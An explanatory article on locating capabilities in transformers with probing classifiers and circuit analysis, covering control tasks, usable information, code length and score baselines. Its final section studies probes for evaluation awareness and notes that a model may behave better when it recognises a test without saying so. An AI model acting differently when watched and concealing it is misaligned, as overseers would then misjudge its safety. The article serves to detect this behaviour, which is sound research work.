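# Locating a capability in a transformer: what probing classifiers and circuit analysis can and cannot show

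## What it can mean for a capability to have a location

Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, is about locating capabilities. A language model can finish a sentence grammatically, recall a fact or add two numbers, and researchers want to know which of its internal parts it uses for each. They have two main families of methods for transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. One is probing, in which they train a small classifier, called a probing classifier or probe, to predict some property of the text from the model's internal numbers. The other is circuit analysis, in which they change those numbers while the model runs and look for the parts the behaviour depends on.

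Probing and circuit analysis both lead to statements such as "the model handles agreement at layer 20". Such a statement can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. This section uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are" to distinguish these meanings. A model that prefers "are" to "is" here has used the number of the subject, "keys", and ignored "cabinet", which is singular and nearer to the verb. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. According to *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), to get agreement right a model has to detect the number of the noun and of the verb, store it over the words between them, and work out which noun belongs to which verb.

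### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example, we can treat each word as one token. Every token has a position in the sequence, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. This vector is a list of 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) and several thousand in larger models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 24 in GPT-2 Medium. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at a position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is".

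Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers communicate through it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

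$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $h'_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1})$ is the stream halfway through that layer. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. An activation is any vector the model computes at a given layer and position for a given input, including the stream itself and the output of a single component.

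The two kinds of component differ in what they can reach. An attention head computes a weight $A_{t,t'}$ for each pair of positions and adds to the stream at position $t$ the vector

$$W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}$$

The attention weights determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and how it writes the result. An MLP block applies the same function, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, to each position separately, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, so only attention moves information between positions. GPT-2 predicts the verb at the position of the last word so far, "cabinet". The information that "keys" is plural can reach that position only through attention heads, either in one step or through the positions of other words.

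The first ambiguity in "at layer 20" arises because the stream is a sum. The phrase can refer to the stream after layer 20, which contains whatever earlier layers wrote that has not since been removed, or only to what the heads and MLP block of layer 20 added. For example, a plural marking written at layer 3 can be present in the stream at layer 20 even if layer 20 did not contribute to it.

### Information and computation

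That ambiguity comes from the difference between information and computation. The subject's number is a variable, and in the example its value is "plural". The model must derive this value from the word "keys", select "keys" over "cabinet", carry the value to the position of the prediction, and use it to raise the logit for "are". Each of these operations may happen in a different place, and between them the value may stay in the residual stream for many layers while nothing uses it.

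Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, distinguish how much information a layer holds from how easily a linear classifier can use it. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer it was computed from. If $X \to Y \to Z$ is a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information. Yet when they trained linear classifiers on successive layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, because the later layers had put existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds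 at least as much information, but a person can readily recognize the lion only in the photograph.

In a transformer, the inequality holds for all positions of a layer taken together. A single position can gain information from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions. For example, the position where the model must choose the verb starts with no information about the subject's number and gains it in later layers.

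### Five claims in one sentence

A report that subject number is at layer 20 of GPT-2 Medium may mean only that number is decodable there, which means that a probe of some stated kind, given activations from that layer, predicts "singular" or "plural" better than a stated baseline. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) measured decodability in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads a whole sentence at once and fills in a masked word. A linear probe on a noun's activation could remove nearly all uncertainty about the noun's number at every layer, including the embedding. At the position of a masked verb, it could remove none at the embedding and nearly all by the middle layers. If being decodable counts as having a location, the noun's number is located at every layer at the noun's own position, so this definition does not single out any one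 layer there.

A different claim is that the output depends on the information at that place. Researchers test this by removing the information and checking whether agreement gets worse. Lasri and colleagues erased number from BERT's activations by altering the vectors until a linear probe could no longer recover it. Erasing it at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the masked verb hurt agreement only after layer 9. So in the top layers, a probe can still recover the number at the noun, but BERT's choice of verb no longer depends on it there. The masked verb's activation contains the number by about layer 7, but erasing it that early does little damage, presumably because other positions still hold the number and later heads supply it again.

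Neither result shows where the model computes anything. To show that, the researcher has to find the operation, meaning the component that takes the value in one place or form and produces it in another. In agreement, the easiest step to isolate is the transfer from noun to verb, since attention must perform it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) contains a very clean example. Its test model has two layers with one head each, was trained only on templated agreement sentences, and reaches over 99% accuracy. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in one layer cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level. In the fourth run, the other layer performed part of the transfer, and accuracy collapsed only when attention was blocked in both layers.

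The location is less clear in BERT. Lasri and colleagues found that blocking attention in any single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the direct route from the masked verb to the noun over layers 6 to 10 reduced accuracy by roughly 10%. Blocking every word's attention to the noun reduced it by up to about 40%, with the largest effect over layers 2 to 8. Much of the number information therefore reaches the verb through intermediate words, over a range of layers.

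Fourth, the researcher may mean that a named set of components is enough to produce the behaviour. These components and the connections between them form a subgraph of the model called a circuit. The circuit is sufficient if the model still prefers "are" when everything outside the circuit is replaced by something uninformative. A component or group of components is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. A group of heads can be sufficient without being necessary, as when two groups each supply the grammatical number of "keys". *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no particular circuit in GPT-2 whose removal substantially lowered agreement performance, and suggests that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly.

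A set that is sufficient for a capability can consist of directions in the model's state or of components such as heads and MLP blocks, and evidence for one kind of set is not evidence for the other. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) studied prompts such as "The key to the cabinets" in six language models and found one direction in a late layer that was sufficient for subject-verb agreement. The score was the probability that a plural prompt produces a stronger preference for a plural verb than a singular prompt does, so 0.5 is chance. At layer 22 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, the score was 0.93 in the intact model, above 0.99 with only that direction kept, and 0.22 with only that direction removed. (The last score may be below chance because the attractors, nouns such as "cabinets", had the opposite number to the subject and still influenced the verb after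 the subject's number was removed.) But all the earlier layers had run as usual to compute the right value for that direction. The experiment therefore shows that one direction is sufficient at that layer, but it does not identify a set of heads and MLP blocks that could do the task alone.

Finally, "at layer 20" may be a claim about control, meaning that a change there alters the behaviour as intended rather than just damaging it. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, use accuracy to tell the two apart. An intervention on BERT's activations that pushes accuracy down to 50% has destroyed the number information, while one that pushes it to nearly zero has written in the opposite number, and BERT conjugates accordingly. They reflected the activations through a small subspace that encodes number. When they did this at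 every position in layer 8, BERT went from conjugating 91.7% of verbs correctly to conjugating 84.6% incorrectly. Changing the activations at the subject's position alone lowered accuracy only to 57.5%. They also checked whether the intervention left other predictions intact. Applied to words that are neither nouns nor verbs, it did not worsen BERT's predictions of those words, whereas an intervention along eight random dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold.

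Any of the five claims can also be true of some sentences and false of others. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" carries the subject's number, and Hao and Linzen could reverse the number of the verb BERT predicted by changing its representation at that one position, at any layer up to the sixth. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows the subject's number. Changing the representation at the subject's position, alone or together with the one at "admires", had no effect there because BERT had already distributed the number more widely. A location for "agreement" found on the first kind of sentence would therefore be wrong for the second.

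### Two traditions and what each needs

Probing developed in two fields at about the same time. Alain and Bengio, working on image classifiers, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. Their probe is a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, and they train only $W$ and $b$ while the network stays frozen. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the idea in computational linguistics to work from 2015 on what word embeddings encode.

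The linguists' name "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained recurrent networks to solve bracketed sums and described two procedures the networks might be following, each of which requires storing different intermediate results. They reasoned that if a network computes a quantity, or merely keeps track of it, a classifier should be able to extract it from the network's state. A running total was much easier to extract than the results of separate brackets (correlations of 0.95 and 0.52 with the true values), so they concluded that the network roughly kept a running total. They inferred what the network computes directly from what information its state contains, and much of the later argument about probes concerns that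 inference.

To train and score a probe, a researcher needs sentences labelled with the value of the property, here whether the subject is singular or plural. Hao and Linzen used a balanced set of 4,000 activations for each trial. The researcher doesn't need to check what the model predicts, which Belinkov considers the main limitation of the method.

Circuit analysis began with vision models. Barez and colleagues date the programme to work by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2020, which treated networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach a year later to toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. In 2022 Wang and colleagues applied it to a real language model, GPT-2 Small, and described a circuit of 26 attention heads that picks the right name to finish a sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*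 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which starts from components and looks for their roles, from concept-based work such as probing, which starts from a role and looks for components that fill it.

For circuit analysis the researcher needs a measure of behaviour and something to contrast the input with. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the basic quantity, the indirect effect of a component $z$ on input $x$, as

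$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

The measure $m$ might be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The value $z_1$ is the component's activation when the model runs normally on "The keys to the cabinet", and $z_2$ is the value that the researcher puts in its place. The usual choices for $z_2$ are zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from a contrasting input such as "The key to the cabinet". The last choice, called activation patching, reintroduces the label, because the two sentences differ in exactly the property under study. Setting $z_2$ to zero shows what happens when the component contributes nothing, including anything unrelated to number, whereas using the activation from the singular sentence shows what happens when that one component behaves as if there were only one key.

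## Training a probe and judging its accuracy

Probes are a sensible place to start an investigation because they take little compute to train and leave the model unchanged. Training one is routine, but interpreting the result is harder. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8, then asks whether that is high or low and what to compare it with.

### The procedure

Suppose a probe must label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the Penn Treebank, a standard labelled corpus with 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks rather than transformer layers. ELMo has an embedding layer (layer 0), which processes each word alone, and two further layers that use the context. Much of the debate about how to judge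 probes has been about ELMo, but the arguments also apply to transformers.

The investigator runs the model on the labelled sentences and saves the activation $h$ at one layer, at the position of the word in question. The model's weights stay frozen, and the usual probe is the linear classifier that Alain and Bengio used:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ has one row for each label and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable. The investigator then measures accuracy on sentences that the probe has not seen, and repeats the whole procedure for every layer to get a curve of accuracy against depth.

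In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 12 properties at every layer of two open transformers, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They did this at 19 points during the models' training, with three random seeds each time.

The fewer the labelled examples, the larger a difference in accuracy between layers must be to be worth interpreting. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest collecting enough data to guarantee that each probe's accuracy falls short of the best it could achieve by no more than half the observed difference. By their calculation, getting within 5 percentage points takes about 40,000 training examples when the activations have 4,096 dimensions. This is a worst-case figure, but they also warn that a difference of half a point in a pilot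 study may be no difference at all. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that changing the random seed changed which of two ELMo layers scored higher. With one seed, a probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it scored 97.38% and 97.48%.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

The probe above is linear. The common alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function. An MLP probe is separate from the MLP blocks inside a transformer. With ELMo's 1,024-dimensional activations and 45 tags, a linear probe has about 46,000 parameters, and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

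The main reason to prefer a linear probe is that it finds only information in a simple form, which later parts of the model could easily use. An attention head, for example, also starts by multiplying activations by a matrix. But a transformer's MLP blocks are nonlinear, so the model may well use information that no linear probe can find. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of such information when they trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy, while an MLP probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%.

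In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. On this view there is no single correct probe, but a claim that a property is decodable has to state the kind of probe, because "linearly decodable" and "decodable by an MLP" are different findings.

### Random labels and random models

A powerful probe may score well because it has learned the task from its own training data. For example, it could identify the word "keys" from the activation and memorise that "keys" is usually a noun. It would then score well even if the model had not computed parts of speech.

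Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Keys" might always count as a preposition, for instance. The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Probe selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

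$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's layer 1, the linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence that it extracted more information from the activations, because its control score shows that it could have memorised nearly everything, though not that it did so on the real task. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

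The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that probes on layer 1 use word identity as a shortcut.

Another control is to train the same probe on a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained embeddings but put an untrained network on top. The linear probe still reached 96.3%, close to its score on either trained layer, and the MLP reached 97.1%, slightly above its 97.0% on trained layer 2. A score of 97% on a trained layer is therefore not strong evidence that ELMo learned about parts of speech from context, because most of the score appears to come from the individual words.

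The result depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all the weights of GPT-2 Small, including the embeddings. Their linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%, and their MLP probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6%. The two studies differ in other ways, but the trained embeddings probably explain much of the gap between 38.8% and 96.3%.

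Li and colleagues also found a problem with control tasks. When they switched from trained to random GPT-2, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for the MLP. Control accuracy should have stayed the same if it measured only the probe's ability to memorise, so it also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations.

The two controls can give conflicting results for the same method. Li and colleagues developed an alternative to probes by training a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself would output the label. It was the least selective of their three methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet on the random model it scored only 13.1%, barely better than guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learned the least by itself.

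### Why no layer adds information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that extracts information and one that learns the task. They define probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a label $T$ and an activation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe $q$ provides a lower bound:

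$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing $R$, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q(t \mid r)$ over the correct labels. A probe that predicts better gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

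Their definition has an awkward consequence, however. Let $S$ be the input sentence. BERT computes its activations from $S$ alone, so the data processing inequality implies that they contain no more information about the label than $S$ does. Now assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then it is possible in principle to reconstruct $S$ from them, and applying the inequality to this reconstruction gives the reverse result:

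$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild, since an exact coincidence between two vectors of real numbers is vanishingly unlikely. (They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

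So if accuracy rises with depth, the later layers have made the label easier to extract without adding information about it. A single position is an exception, because it can gain information from other positions through attention. But BERT's attention connects all positions from the first layer on, so under the same assumption a single activation identifies the whole sentence after one layer. Later increases in accuracy at that position also come from easier extraction.

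Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would measure facts about language and reveal nothing about the model. They recommend instead studying how easily a probe can extract information, but they don't try to define ease of extraction.

### Measuring ease of extraction

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition that takes the observer's limits into account. Their example is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader without the key can't use that information. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the loss of the best predictor in that family:

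$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

This is ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A transformer layer can therefore make more information about part of speech linearly usable, even though the total stays the same.

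This explains what probes were already measuring, since a linear probe's cross-entropy on held-out data estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$. Hewitt and colleagues used this idea to revisit the question about ELMo's layers. They trained one probe on the layer-0 embedding alone and another on the embedding together with a later layer's activation. The difference between the two is the usable information that the later layer adds to the embedding, so a layer isn't penalized for discarding what the embedding already supplies. With the ordinary comparison, in which each probe sees only one layer, ELMo's layer 1 had 0.20 bits more than the embedding on coarse part-of-speech tags, and layer 2 had 0.16. With the embedding included, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so layer 1's lead over layer 2 fell by half, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, the only part-of-speech information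 that faded in the later layers was information already available in the embedding.

Usable information assumes that the best probe in the family has been found, and ignores how much training that took. Voita and Titov include the effort. They imagine a sender who has both activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, the first $t_1$ labels cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe assigned probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain after every block until all $n$ labels have been sent, and the total is

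$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks, $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, and $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the activation and label of example $j$. The blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples.

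Voita and Titov found that code length separated real labels from random ones where accuracy did not. On ELMo's embedding layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. On layer 1, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Across ten probe configurations on the embedding layer, the code was always shorter for the real tags, although accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

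Code length also separated trained and random models more clearly than accuracy did. When ELMo's upper layers were randomised, part-of-speech accuracy on layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits (on a different and larger dataset). The result can depend on which code is used, though. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, trained layer 2 scored slightly worse than the random version with the variational code (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits) but better with the online code (55 against 65).

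The comparison of ELMo's layers for part of speech now looks like this:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Linear probe selectivity (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Usable information beyond the embedding (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |
| Online code length, shorter is better (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |

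Selectivity is the exception, and the objection from *Probing via Prompting* explains why. Layer 2 has the higher selectivity because words are harder to identify from it, which lowers the linear probe's control accuracy (65.2% against 71.2%). That does not make parts of speech easier to extract, so selectivity is better suited to comparing probes on one layer than to comparing layers.

### Floors and ceilings

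These measures still leave open how much of a score the input text alone could have produced, and how high the score could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already achieves, for example counts of the letter sequences in a name. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

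$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that had to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model must infer how much the true effects vary from study to study. Garg probed for the total weight and scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that it predicts. When he switched to noisier studies, $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The data had become less informative, but the representation was about as good as before. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

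Garg then rescored several well-known claims about language models. One is that Llama-2 models represent the locations of places, because linear probes can predict a place's coordinates from the model's activations on its name. For places worldwide, predictions from the spelling of the name alone reach an $R^2$ of 0.61. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.91 and so recovered (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the headroom, which means the claim holds up for places worldwide. It does not hold up for places within New York City, where spelling alone reaches 0.33 and the probes reached 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the largest. Names in the New York dataset often include a borough or a number, which may be all that the probes used.

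The evidence that models represent whether a statement is true is mixed. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a classifier that sees only the wording reaches 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score on those statements is weak evidence. However, when trained on the number statements and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation, the wording classifier falls to 49%, about chance, while the published probes reach 97%, so wording can't explain the probes' accuracy on the translation statements.

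The claim that shrinks most is that a chatbot's activations represent its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Published probes scored between 94% and 98%, but a classifier that reads the conversation itself scores between 92% and 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them. (He also rescored probes on a model that plays the board game Othello, a case for a later section.)

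The rescored percentages are approximate. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for places, truth or user attributes and set it to 1, so the recovered share is too low if the real ceiling is below 1. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share. The floor also comes from the best of several decoders, some nonlinear, whereas the published geography probes are linear. A linear probe that falls below the floor may be missing information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

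### What high and low accuracies support

If a probe's accuracy on held-out data is well above both the floor and its accuracy on a random model, the investigator can say that the property is decodable at that layer and position, by that kind of probe, on that kind of text. This conclusion assumes that the labels don't coincide with some other feature of the text, which needs a separate check. It does not establish that the model uses the property or that that layer computed it. If several layers all score close to 100%, the investigator can't rank them by accuracy.

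Low accuracy is weaker evidence that a property is absent from the activations than researchers have often assumed. Belinkov quotes early studies that took it to mean that the property was absent, or at least not there in a useful form. Pimentel and colleagues showed how this inference can fail by comparing a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In Turkish, their probe was left with 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech when it used BERT and 0.23 bits when it used fastText. BERT did worse in six of eleven languages. Yet if BERT's activations identify the word, as the researchers assume, those activations can't contain less information than fastText's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's worse results to limited training data, which made the relevant function hard to learn.

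A low score therefore means that this kind of probe, trained on this many examples, did not extract the property at this layer and position. Before concluding that the model lacks the property, an investigator should try more data, a nonlinear probe and other positions, and check that the input determines the label. A low linear score is more informative when the next layer's score at the same position is much higher. The computation between the two layers has then either moved the property to that position or put it into linear form, so the later layer's attention heads and MLP block are natural candidates for an intervention.

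## Checking that the probe reads the intended property

Suppose an investigator trains a probe for subject number only on phrases like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets", where both nouns have the same number. The probe could learn to read the number of the last noun and still score perfectly. Held-out phrases from the same collection would not expose the mistake, because the nouns match there too. A control task with random labels would not expose it either, because it only measures how much a probe can memorise. To find the mistake, the investigator would have to test the probe on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the nouns differ in number.

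The number of the last noun is a spurious cue here, meaning a feature that accompanies the intended property in the training data but is not that property. Such cues are harder to avoid when the property is abstract. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in safety tests than it is, and it may not mention that it noticed. Several groups have therefore looked for evaluation awareness with probes. They usually train the probes on benchmark questions (standardised test items, often multiple choice) and messages from real chats. These differ in format, topic and length as well as purpose, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

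### Crossed designs and matched pairs

The most direct check is to vary the property and the suspected cue independently. Devbunova (2026), *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for context and format in the open chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four sets of prompts. The first two were the usual ones: questions from three benchmarks, and opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the third, another language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth was opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark about everyday dialogue. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the first two sets, so length could not separate them.

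One linear probe was trained on only the two usual sets, and a second on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Correct label | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
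| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With each set weighted equally, the first probe was 51% accurate, which is chance, and the second was 98% accurate. The first probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Formal language did not trigger it, since it classified almost none of the ShareGPT messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a template. The pattern was nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so comparing layers would not have exposed the problem.

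Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned context, but this is uncertain because each of the four sets came from a different source and the probe's held-out prompts came from the same sets. An opening line from MuTual contains little to suggest a test, so a score of 100% may mean that the probe recognises the dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests used in safety testing, and neither probe classified any of their prompts as evaluation, although the model may not recognise those as tests either. A crossed design rules out only the cue that the investigator crossed, so a probe may still rely on other cues that correlate with the label.

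Format may also not be a spurious cue, since models may themselves recognise tests by their format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had 32 open models judge whether prompts from Devbunova's four sets were for evaluation or deployment. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation prompt receives a higher score than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance. The best model reached only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, against 0.644 on ordinary transcripts, because it too relied on format. A probe for format may therefore read something the model uses to judge whether it is being tested. But the probe can't distinguish a model that has recognised a test from one that has only recognised a multiple-choice question.

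Another way to separate the property from its cues is to build the probe from matched pairs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Their probe is the average difference between the activations at the last token:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i^{-})\right)$$

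Here $x_i^{+}$ is the deployment version of pair $i$, $x_i^{-}$ is the evaluation version, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto this direction. On real chat messages and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models, while random directions scored near 0.5.

The probe can't have learned the benchmark format from these pairs, as it could from the usual training data. But Heidari and her co-authors acknowledge that the prompts used to score it still differ in topic, style and length, so the direction may separate them by those differences rather than by whether the model is being tested. In one model, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, the reverse of the orientation calibrated on two other benchmarks. If the direction represented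 being tested, its sign should not change between benchmarks.

Matched pairs can also test a finished probe. The investigator changes only the property in some pairs and only the wording in others, then compares how far the probe's score moves in each case. *CG-Probes* (2026) reports ratios of property effect to wording effect of 3.7 and 6.2 for probes that grade two properties of patients' queries, which is good evidence that those probes respond to more than phrasing.

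### Transfer to new templates and topics

Crossing works only for cues the investigator has thought of. A transfer test can catch others by applying the probe to templates, topics or datasets absent from its training data.

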